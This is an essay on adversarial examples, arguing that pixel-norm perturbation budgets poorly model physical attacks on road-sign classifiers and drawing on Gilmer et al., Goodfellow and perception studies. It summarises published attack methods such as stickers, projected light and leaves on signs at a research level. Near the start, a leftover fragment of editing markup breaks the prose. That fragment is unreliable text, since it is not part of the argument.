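# Why pixel-norm perturbation budgets fail as threat models for physical-world attacks

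## What a pixel-norm budget is and where it came from

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known examples, someone changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) then mislabels the photograph, which it had labeled correctly before. This worries people outside the laboratory because driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use the same kind of model to read signs and find pedestrians.

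text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
- The last sentence keeps the fact that road attackers alter objects and can't access pixel values.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Research on such attacks needs some limit on what the attacker may change, because otherwise the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. Most researchers compare the changed image with the original pixel by pixel, reduce the differences to a single number called a norm, and allow any change whose norm is at most ε (epsilon), the pixel-norm budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this setup corresponds to no specific security concern. Their objection is strongest for attacks on the road, where an attacker alters objects and has no access to pixel values.

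### Images, scales and norms

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers, or vector. A greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide has h × w numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The length of the list is its dimension, d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, d is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528.

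Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1, and write budgets as fractions of 255 so that they can be read on either scale. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, equals 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the changed image and the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms widely used to measure it. The L0 norm is the number of pixel values changed, by whatever amount. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change made to any single value.

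Changing a four-pixel greyscale image from (100, 150, 200, 50) to (108, 150, 194, 50) gives a perturbation of (8, 0, −6, 0).

| Norm | Calculation | On the 0-to-255 scale | On the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | two values differ | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | √(8² + 6²) | 10 | 0.039 |
| L∞ | larger of 8 and 6 | 8 | 0.031 |

The changed image just fits an L∞ budget of 8/255. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels in the L0 norm, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colours change.)

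An image's norm ball contains every image within distance ε of it, and the choice of norm determines which images those are. Turning one pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image from black to white produces a change with an L∞ norm of 1, about 32 times a budget of 8/255, but an L2 norm of only √3, about 1.7. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255 produces a faint change that exactly meets the L∞ budget, but its L2 norm is about 12.2, seven times that of the single white pixel, so the two norms rank the changes in opposite order.

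### Attacks, adversarial training and certificates

An attacker with a budget faces an optimisation problem. Classifiers come with a loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the problem in its usual form, which in plain notation is:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

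Here x is the original image, y its correct label, and ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. Trying every allowed perturbation is infeasible because, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values can take up to 17 levels, and the number of possible images has about 185,000 digits.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed as the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts somewhere inside the ball and computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that is now more than ε from its original is moved back to the edge of the permitted range (this is the projection), and the procedure repeats. In the four-pixel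 image, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 would move to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, and stay there, if raising it always raised the loss.

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss that is lower than the global one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum might exist.

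In each round of adversarial training, PGD finds damaging perturbations of the training images, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to give the perturbed images their original labels. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%.

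Percentages of this kind measure how often particular attacks failed, which is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Defensive distillation had appeared to cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner built better attacks that succeeded every time. Later defences have also looked stronger than they were. Khan and colleagues report that when the makers of AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, ran it on 49 published defences, accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13.

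A certificate is a proof that the model's answer stays the same for every perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee holds whatever the source of the perturbation, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it later. A failed attack does not establish any bound on the distance to the nearest error. Carlini and Wagner explain that a successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance, while a proof gives a lower bound.

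Every certificate is defined for a particular norm, however. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the strongest methods for L2 perturbations. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. Neither method offers any guarantee for perturbations larger than the certified radius.

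### From a curiosity to a benchmark

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported these errors in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), without using a budget. They were testing the assumption that a change too small to alter what a picture shows should not alter its label. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network output a label of their choosing. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the distortion averaged 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale over 64 images, less than two brightness steps out of 255. All the altered pictures they printed were classified as ostriches. Digits that random noise had made almost unreadable to people were still classified correctly 51% of the time, while far fainter optimised changes reduced accuracy to zero.

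A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fixed limit based on how digital images are stored. An 8-bit file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when every value differs by less than that. A limit on the largest change to any single value is a limit in the L∞ norm. The paper then showed how such small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n. With 150,528 inputs and ε at 1/255, the increase is about 590 times m, though no single value has moved by more than 1/255.

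"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used ε = 0.007 for its demonstration on photographs, with a one-step attack that was the forerunner of PGD. On handwritten digits it used 0.25, which is a visible change, and gave a different justification. Nearly every pixel in those images is either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits easily after the change. Training on perturbed digits cut one network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. So from the start, ε could mean either a change too small for a sensor to record or how far an image may change before it needs a new label.

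The second meaning made the norm ball useful as a benchmark. Scoring a classifier on a new image requires the correct label, and asking people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Inside a small enough ball, the original image's label still applies, so nobody needs to ask. The 2014 paper already describes adversarial training as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The word "toy" came later. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the write-up of a lecture, puts the method under the heading "Norm Balls: A Toy Game". Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote that the method was meant in 2014 as a toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems.

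Goodfellow says the aim is to test as many inputs as possible, not to keep perturbations invisible, so researchers should make ε as large as they can without changing the class. He defended the L∞ norm on the same ground, by comparing distances between digit images. In L2, the closest pair of different digits he found was a 4 and a 9 at distance 2.83, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was still plainly a 4 but lay 4.8 from its clean original, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could also include a different digit. In L∞, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a ball could include the noisy 4 without including a different digit. The argument is sound for black-and-white digits, and Goodfellow called the choice of norm highly dependent on the application. He also said that these norm-constrained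 games are tools for basic research and do not model real security.

Other researchers had meanwhile begun to treat the ball as a model of an attacker. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the set of allowed perturbations "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". They chose the L∞ ball as a recently studied stand-in for perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future work. I think much of the later trouble comes from using a device for copying labels to model an attacker, because the labelling argument has nothing to do with what an attacker can do. By mid-2018 Gilmer and colleagues could point to well over fifty defence papers that used the same rules.

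### The convention in 2026

Eight years later the rules are much the same. RobustBench is the reference ranking of robust image classifiers. Its main table for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used that ranking to choose models for a study of human and machine vision. The strongest of their four main classifiers correctly classified 79.7% of clean images and 62.3% of attacked ones; the weakest managed 71.0% and 42.2%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results under L∞ limits with AutoAttack, PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's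 attack.

Research on driving also uses pixel-norm budgets. *Off the Rails* (2026), which studies software that plans a car's path from camera images, tests L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and adopts 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses PGD within an L∞ ball.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* to ranking models at a single ε. When they moved the budget away from RobustBench's value, all ten ImageNet models they compared shifted by at least two places in the ranking. They propose plotting accuracy against ε over a range of values, in the L0, L2 and L∞ norms and in L1, the sum of the absolute changes. This avoids relying on a single ε but still measures attacks by their pixel norm.

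### What a threat model is for

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a scientific reason for writing one down, which is that a claim of robustness is otherwise either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute. A claim that a model withstands L2 perturbations up to 1.5 can be tested fairly, and an attack that exceeds 1.5 does not refute it, even if the result is instructive. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on their surroundings, also warns that attack success rates mean little without a defined threat model and can't be compared across different ones.

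A threat model should be precise, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of failed defences, adds that it should also contain no unrealistic constraints. The norm ball constrains what the attacker can do, so it stands in for the action space, the set of inputs an attacker can present to the system. *Physical AI* (2026) counts physical proximity among the capabilities that distinguish attackers. For an attacker standing beside a road, the action space is the set of images a car's camera would record after the attacker altered a sign, its surroundings or its lighting.

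Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and do not match real threats well. They defend them by arguing that a classifier that is not robust inside the ball is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks either, though robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. Whether results inside the ball carry over to realistic attacks, in either case, depends on how the ball and the action space overlap.

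A proof that covers the ball covers every feasible attack only if all those attacks lie inside the ball. It does not apply to any that lie outside, however large the share of images it certifies.

If the ball contains only images that an attacker could produce by altering a real scene, every error inside it is exploitable. If it also contains images that no such alteration could produce, an error on one of them may threaten nobody, and a model trained to avoid that error may have lost accuracy on ordinary images without becoming safer. A ball can include these impossible images and also omit images that attackers can produce. In that case, neither a robustness certificate nor a successful attack inside the ball necessarily carries over to the road, and only experiments with real objects and cameras can show whether it does.

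## The stop sign argument in "Motivating the Rules of the Game"

"Motivating the Rules of the Game", published in July 2018 by Gilmer and colleagues, four researchers at Google and one at Princeton, argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in the name of security should be able to name at least one real system whose attackers must follow them. The researchers, including Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the L∞ budget four years earlier, found no such system for pixel-norm budgets. The example they saw most often in defence papers was a stop sign.

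### Five action spaces

The paper describes an attacker's action space mainly by what the attacker starts with and what people must still see in the result. Some attackers have to alter an image or object they are given, while others can create an input from scratch.

| Action space | Starting point | What the result must satisfy | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Fixed | Nobody can detect the change | Light on one particular stop sign, flickering too fast for people to see |
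| Content-preserving perturbation | Fixed | The content is clearly the same | Graffiti on that sign, which drivers still read as "stop" |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | It looks like a real, ordinary input | A normal-looking roadside poster that cars take for a stop sign |
| Content-constrained input | Free | It carries some required content | Any stop sign the attacker likes, even a home-made one, if drivers recognise it |
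| Unconstrained input | Free | Nothing | A bag over the sign |

A norm budget measures distance from a clean original, and only the first two rows have one. Someone who designs a poster that cars misread has not perturbed anything. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such an attack, which requires that people not see the target sign in the object and that the object look realistic and inconspicuous. In a user study, 21% of participants took its generated objects for a normal sign. For a rival method whose objects carried the word "STOP", 68% saw a stop sign. This all but disqualifies the rival method, because a machine that reads an object as a stop sign has not been fooled if people read it the same way.

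Most of the cases in Gilmer and colleagues come from outside driving, and the attackers can change the input far more than a norm ball allows. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Spammers compose image adverts from scratch. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera.

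### The search for a case that needs invisibility

"Motivating the Rules of the Game" found no compelling case in which an attacker would be limited to indistinguishable perturbations. A less noticeable change would often help an attacker, who could deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone caught on. But an attacker who could not make an invisible change could still try a visible one or start from a different image.

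Number plates come fairly close to justifying a limit on visible changes, because a driver who wants to avoid camera fines has some reason to keep the plate looking normal in case the police stop the car for something else. But staff can review the photographs, and anyone fined by mistake can contest it, so a person will most likely look at a plate that fools only the software. Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer simulated mud, a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the photograph. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) has since attacked an open-source plate reader under a different restriction, that the altered plate should not clearly break existing law. There is no obvious way to write that restriction as a value of ε.

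Two later papers offer better candidates. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a light that flickers on a sign too fast for people to see but leaves stripes in a camera's image. The attack works on one vehicle at a time, and the attacker has to know the camera and have access to the model. People beside the road see nothing odd, but this doesn't limit how much the recorded pixel values change.

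The other candidate comes from elections. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which levels of noise were imperceptible. In the L∞ norm, the level was 16/255. Election staff who handle many copies of one form know what a clean copy looks like, so an attacker may need the change to go unseen, though that would not justify a budget for road signs. Gilmer and colleagues allowed that such a case might turn up, and asked researchers to study it empirically if it did.

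Even if an attack did need to be invisible, a pixel norm would not be the right way to measure invisibility. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any of the pixel norms.

### From stickers to a felled sign

In the defence papers, the attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues start from the attacker's goal, which is to make cars crash at a junction. That goal does not require small changes. The attacker can scratch or deface the sign, put any sticker on it or alter its surroundings, and the resulting change in the image can be arbitrarily large.

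"Motivating the Rules of the Game" then points out that the best-known sticker attack of the time took much more effort and expertise than covering the sign with a picture of another sign, putting a bag over it or knocking it over. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and at any image size, which is hard to achieve with subtle changes to a standing sign. The paper includes a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground to show that signs already get knocked over.

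Wind blows stop signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also miss some signs in perfect condition. Designers therefore have to make a self-driving car safe when it fails to detect a stop sign, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that it is not obviously worth making a classifier worse at reading ordinary signs so that it can withstand tiny perturbations.

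*Motivating the Rules of the Game* has held up well in its account of what attackers can do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), by Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, draws on a security review with full access to deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users. (Evtimov had earlier co-authored the sticker attack.) They report that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to a model's inputs and need not keep their changes small. For cars, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) explains that an attacker with no access to the vehicle's internal network cannot feed it a digitally altered image and so has to alter the sign.

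Some evidence also suggests that a model's error need not become a driving error. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with patches that make a car's model report a stop sign. In several tests, the model often reported stop signs but the car did not stop. The researchers leave the reason for future work, so this is only weak evidence that the rest of a car's software will catch such mistakes. The tests also involved false stop signs, which are a different problem from missed ones.

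### What a felled sign cannot do

The claim about what attackers would choose is weaker. A knocked-down sign also affects human drivers, so somebody is likely to report it and a road crew will put it back. A sticker that drivers ignore may stay up for much longer. An attacker who wants to harm only self-driving cars, or only one company's cars, needs everyone else to keep stopping. Knocking over a sign also doesn't help an attacker who wants cars to brake where there is no stop sign.

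Some researchers have designed attacks around deniability. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) uses a leaf, stuck to the sign, that could have come from a nearby tree. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) simulates damage that looks like ordinary weathering. Crude attacks can be deniable too. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests dangling a fake tree branch in front of the sign. This takes no expertise, but it also hides the sign from drivers.

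Stickers can also draw attention. *SLAP* (2020) rejects them for attacks on a particular vehicle, because a sticker would affect every passing car and passengers would grow suspicious when cars failed to stop. It uses a projector instead, so the change lasts only briefly. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) responds to the usual objection that someone would notice a visibly altered traffic sign and report it. He argues that nobody can watch every input all the time, so an attacker can wait until no one is looking.

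The difference in effort has also shrunk since 2018. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a plain black or white sticker can make a model misclassify a street sign with up to 90% confidence, and that attackers can try out positions on Street View images. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* used commercial AI coding agents to write all its code, to test whether such tools help attackers with few resources. Motive may now be a bigger obstacle than skill. Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

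So some attackers would have good reason to prefer a sticker to a felled sign, but their attacks still fall outside the norm ball. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, and a dark leaf or a black sticker on white lettering changes the pixels it covers by many times that. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* set its maximum damage at the level where about 98% of attacks on the test set succeeded, not by what people can perceive. A discreet attacker on the road needs a sign that looks ordinary to people who have no clean photograph to compare it with. In the taxonomy, such an input is non-suspicious, which is a much looser requirement than indistinguishable.

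### Attacks that change nothing

Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker could succeed under a given set of rules without altering the input. In the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on unaltered test images, so this attack would work against all of them unless the rules forbade it.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out how much damage it can do. If a model errs on a fraction r of ordinary images, an attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake, and can then repeat that image indefinitely. Over m submissions the error rate becomes:

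error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m

If a model errs on 2% of ordinary images, an attacker with 10,000 submissions finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the model would have to err on only about one ordinary image in 10,000.

If a defence lowers accuracy on clean images, an attacker needs fewer tries to find an error. If it raised the error rate from 2% to 8%, the average number of tries would fall from 50 to 12.5. Many of the defences in the survey raised the error rate, so by this measure they made the model easier to attack. The loss of accuracy can still be substantial. The strongest of the robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues studied got about one clean image in five wrong, so an attacker would need about five tries.

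Cars make mistakes like these even without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) recounts that one Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, and another mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

The attack is still less alarming on the road than the 99.5% figure suggests, because that figure assumes the attacker can submit exactly the same image repeatedly. This is easy with a file, but a car's camera sees a sign from changing distances and in changing light. And if a car already misses a certain stop sign, it will do so whether or not an attacker knows. An attacker gains more by finding a movable object that cars misread, such as a shop sign. Goodfellow adds that much depends on whether attackers can search in private. His example is a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance, where attackers risk arrest with every failed attempt unless they can buy the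 same system and test it offline. Anyone who can buy or rent a production car can likewise test it in private.

### A robust digit classifier and a changed background

To show what happens outside the L∞ ball, Gilmer and colleagues took the best MNIST defence then available, a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues replaced the limit with a content-preserving rule, which lets the attacker change anything as long as the picture still clearly shows the original digit.

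The first attack divided each image into foreground and background. The foreground was every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of one, counting along rows and columns. The attack kept the foreground fixed and changed the background arbitrarily. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A larger ε would not have helped, because a ball big enough to include these images would also have included images of other digits.

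The second attack drew a random line across the image. It used no information about the network's weights, design or training data, and found an error after a median of six queries.

Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only within the L∞ ball, so neither result refutes their claim. Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail. They give no figure for an undefended network, so we cannot tell from their demonstration whether norm training made the network better or worse against such changes. The demonstration does show that a network can behave almost perfectly inside a ball and still fail completely on images that any person would read correctly. An attacker can also put things in the background of a road sign, but results on small grey digits do not show whether a road-sign classifier would fail as badly.

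### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it, and a subsection gives his objection. His co-authors had argued that a classifier which errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack, and that a defence which raises test error makes a system less secure. Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends on whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, the inputs produced by the one-step attack from 2014 occupy zero volume, yet for most undefended models they contain an error with very high probability, and the attacker knows exactly where to find them.

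He also thought a standard test set a poor guide, because it may not resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a defence costs some accuracy on clean images and gains some under attack, it pays when:

share of inputs under attack > loss / (loss + gain)

In the paper's example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers. That threshold means the defence gained about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it lost on clean images. Goodfellow warned in his 2018 lecture that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, so a better attack would shrink the gain and raise the threshold.

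This is a sensible way to choose a defence, but it does little to justify norm budgets for roadside attacks. The calculation assumes attackers who stay inside the L∞ ball. If attackers beside a road cannot set individual pixel values, such attacks make up almost none of the inputs, and the defence is worthwhile only if it also helps against the attacks they can carry out. Goodfellow did not claim that it would, and one slide in his lecture is titled "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

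Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about how to defend against the test-set attack. They recommended reducing the number of errors. He argued in 2019 that this could not make a fixed model safe, because with any error rate above zero, the attacker's success approaches 100% as the number of submissions grows. He raised the same objection to adversarial training and certified defences, though he thought both were useful against unusual inputs. He proposed models that keep changing after deployment, so that a mistake an attacker has found might not work again.

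### The case for a toy problem

Goodfellow also had a footnote added saying that basic research on small perturbations might matter for security later. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, made a fuller case in 2019. Protecting a system from attackers is only one of the three reasons they give for studying defences. Another is to measure how far machines are from human abilities, since tiny changes that would not fool a person can reduce a model's accuracy to that of guessing.

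The remaining reason is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find it quickly, and if a capable attacker cannot find a failure, one is unlikely to occur by chance. This is a good argument for adversarial testing of cars, but it applies only to the kinds of change the attacker was allowed to search. A search confined to an L∞ ball reveals little about rain, shadows or a bent sign.

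A norm budget also makes claims easy to check. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence against adversarial examples works. No comparable test exists for whether an altered stop sign looks ordinary to a passing driver. Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear rules helped the field grow, but they doubt that the measurements were as reliable as they looked. Computing robustness in a norm exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known. They connect this with the series of defences that proved weaker than first reported.

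Carlini counts more than nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years, and the best results on CIFAR-10 rose steadily at first but have since levelled off. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if researchers cannot make progress on a carefully defined problem, they have little hope with vaguer ones. That would follow if the toy problem were simply an easier version of the real one. But Carlini wonders in the talk whether the toy problem was too hard, because it lets the attacker see the entire model and change any pixel. An attacker on the road cannot change pixels at will, so part of the difficulty may come from a power that this attacker lacks.

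### Is norm robustness a necessary first step?

Many researchers who accept all this still see the norm ball as the place to start. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls it a natural starting point, and Rando and colleagues describe robustness inside it as necessary but not sufficient. But that robustness is necessary only against attackers who can produce every image in the ball, such as people who upload image files to a website, and not against someone who alters a road sign.

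The looser claim from Carlini and colleagues, that failure inside the ball almost certainly means failure under realistic attacks, is a plausible prediction about how models behave. Gilmer and others had earlier proved, for an artificial high-dimensional dataset, that even rare errors on ordinary inputs imply errors close to most other inputs. On that dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model's error rate was below one in a hundred million. If photographs behave the same way, errors inside the ball result from ordinary inaccuracy, which would also leave a model open to other attacks. But nobody had shown that the result holds for photographs. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to reduce ordinary errors. The networks trained on that dataset were already nearly as robust in the L2 norm as their error rates allowed, so they could become much more robust only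 by making fewer errors. Most of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did not reduce ordinary errors on images.

The phrase "first step" also implies that progress inside the ball leads to progress outside it. That was the original hope, but Goodfellow said in a 2018 talk that the results had been disappointing. The best methods trained networks directly on the quantity that the benchmark measures, and the resulting robustness did not extend beyond the ball. Even switching from the L∞ norm to L1 broke the MNIST network. The evidence in 2018 therefore supported norm tests as a warning sign more than it supported norm training as a way to make cars safer.

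Gilmer and colleagues propose a different first step, which is to test models against random changes that leave the content readable, such as added lines or rotations. This first step is logically sound because an expert attacker who can make any such change can also make a random one, so a model that fails on random changes cannot withstand the attacker. They recommend measuring error rates on several families of these changes and keeping some families out of training, so that the score reflects how the model performs on changes it was not trained on.

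## Two experiments on what people notice

Researchers who set a pixel-norm budget often assume that people cannot tell an image within that budget from the original. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that 27 of the 32 papers they surveyed measured attacks with a pixel norm. Of those 27, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

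Two groups tested the assumption on volunteers. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people to name what a changed image showed. Sen and colleagues asked people when a change first became visible. These measurements differ because people can usually see a change well before it alters what they think the picture shows.

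### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Slightly shifted or rotated photographs had already shown that a small norm is not necessary for similarity, because an image can look like the original and still differ from it by a large norm. Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm is sufficient, meaning that every image within a small norm of the original looks like it.

If a small norm is not necessary for a change to go unnoticed, a defence built for the norm ball does not cover changes outside it that people would miss. If a small norm is not sufficient, the ball may contain images that people would label differently from the original. Adversarial training would still give those images the original's label, which would teach the model mistakes. Giving every image in the ball the original's label is justified only if such images are absent or very rare.

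Sharif and colleagues gave different versions of an image to different people and asked each person to choose one of ten labels. They did this instead of asking how similar two images looked, because images can be similar in many ways. If people who see the changed version label it differently from people who see the clean one, the two versions do not look alike. Each of the 399 participants saw only one kind of image: clean images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images at a similar distance that the researchers had designed to mislead both people and the classifier. Each person labelled 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

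For the L0 norm, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, watching the classifier's output and changing as few pixels as possible. The edits covered about 4.5% of the pixels on average, or 35 out of 784. For L2 and L∞, a program altered sets of 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10. It aimed for high structural similarity (SSIM) in the ordinary attacks and low SSIM in the misleading images. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images.

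| Norm and distance | Accuracy on clean images | On ordinary attacks | On images designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People scored 3% on the edited digits, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels, which suggests they read a different digit. Their average confidence was 4.19, close to the 4.47 for clean digits. The altered photographs confused people more than they fooled them, since accuracy stayed above chance and confidence dropped to about 3.

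The researchers searched for misleading images, so the last column shows what the ball permits and is a poor guide to typical attacks. The ordinary attacks at the L0 and L2 distances made no significant difference to accuracy, but the L∞ attack did. Sharif and colleagues caution that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may well be imperceptible, because the norm limit is not the only thing that shapes what an attack produces. A defender can take less comfort from this, because a certificate at one of these distances has to cover every image in the ball, including the ones that people misread.

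The distances were also large. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the common budget of 8/255. An L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the distance produced by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from earlier work and chose 6 by trial because they found no accepted limit. They grant that it may be impossible to mislead people within smaller limits, so their results do not show that anyone would misread an image changed by at most 8/255.

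### Raising a change until people see it

Sen and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on a particular norm or distance. The L2 and L∞ norms belong to a family called p-norms. The recipe is to raise the size of each change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. With p = 2 this gives the L2 norm. As p grows the largest change counts for more, until in the L∞ norm nothing else counts. If a perturbation changes s values, each by the same amount a, its p-norm is:

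(s × a^p)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

If people judged changes by some p-norm, they would notice a change to a given photograph once its norm reached a certain threshold. Two patterns that change the same number of values have the same s, so they would reach that threshold at the same a, whatever p is. If people notice one pattern at a smaller a than the other, no p-norm describes what they notice.

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Participants tested eight simple patterns of change and two from adversarial attacks on each photograph. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change, by one brightness step at a time for the simple patterns, and stopped when they thought the picture had become just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any point. In four extra trials, the picture suddenly turned very noisy at step 20, to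 catch people who were clicking through without looking. Sen and colleagues analysed only the answers of the 42 participants, out of 68, who stopped within two steps of the jump in all four trials.

On the cat, one pattern changed 288 red values scattered at random, and another changed 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37. Colour also mattered. On the panda, the median was 57.5 steps for changes to red values in 288 scattered pixels, but 31 for changes to all three colours in 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values. Any p-norm predicts equal thresholds within each comparison, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

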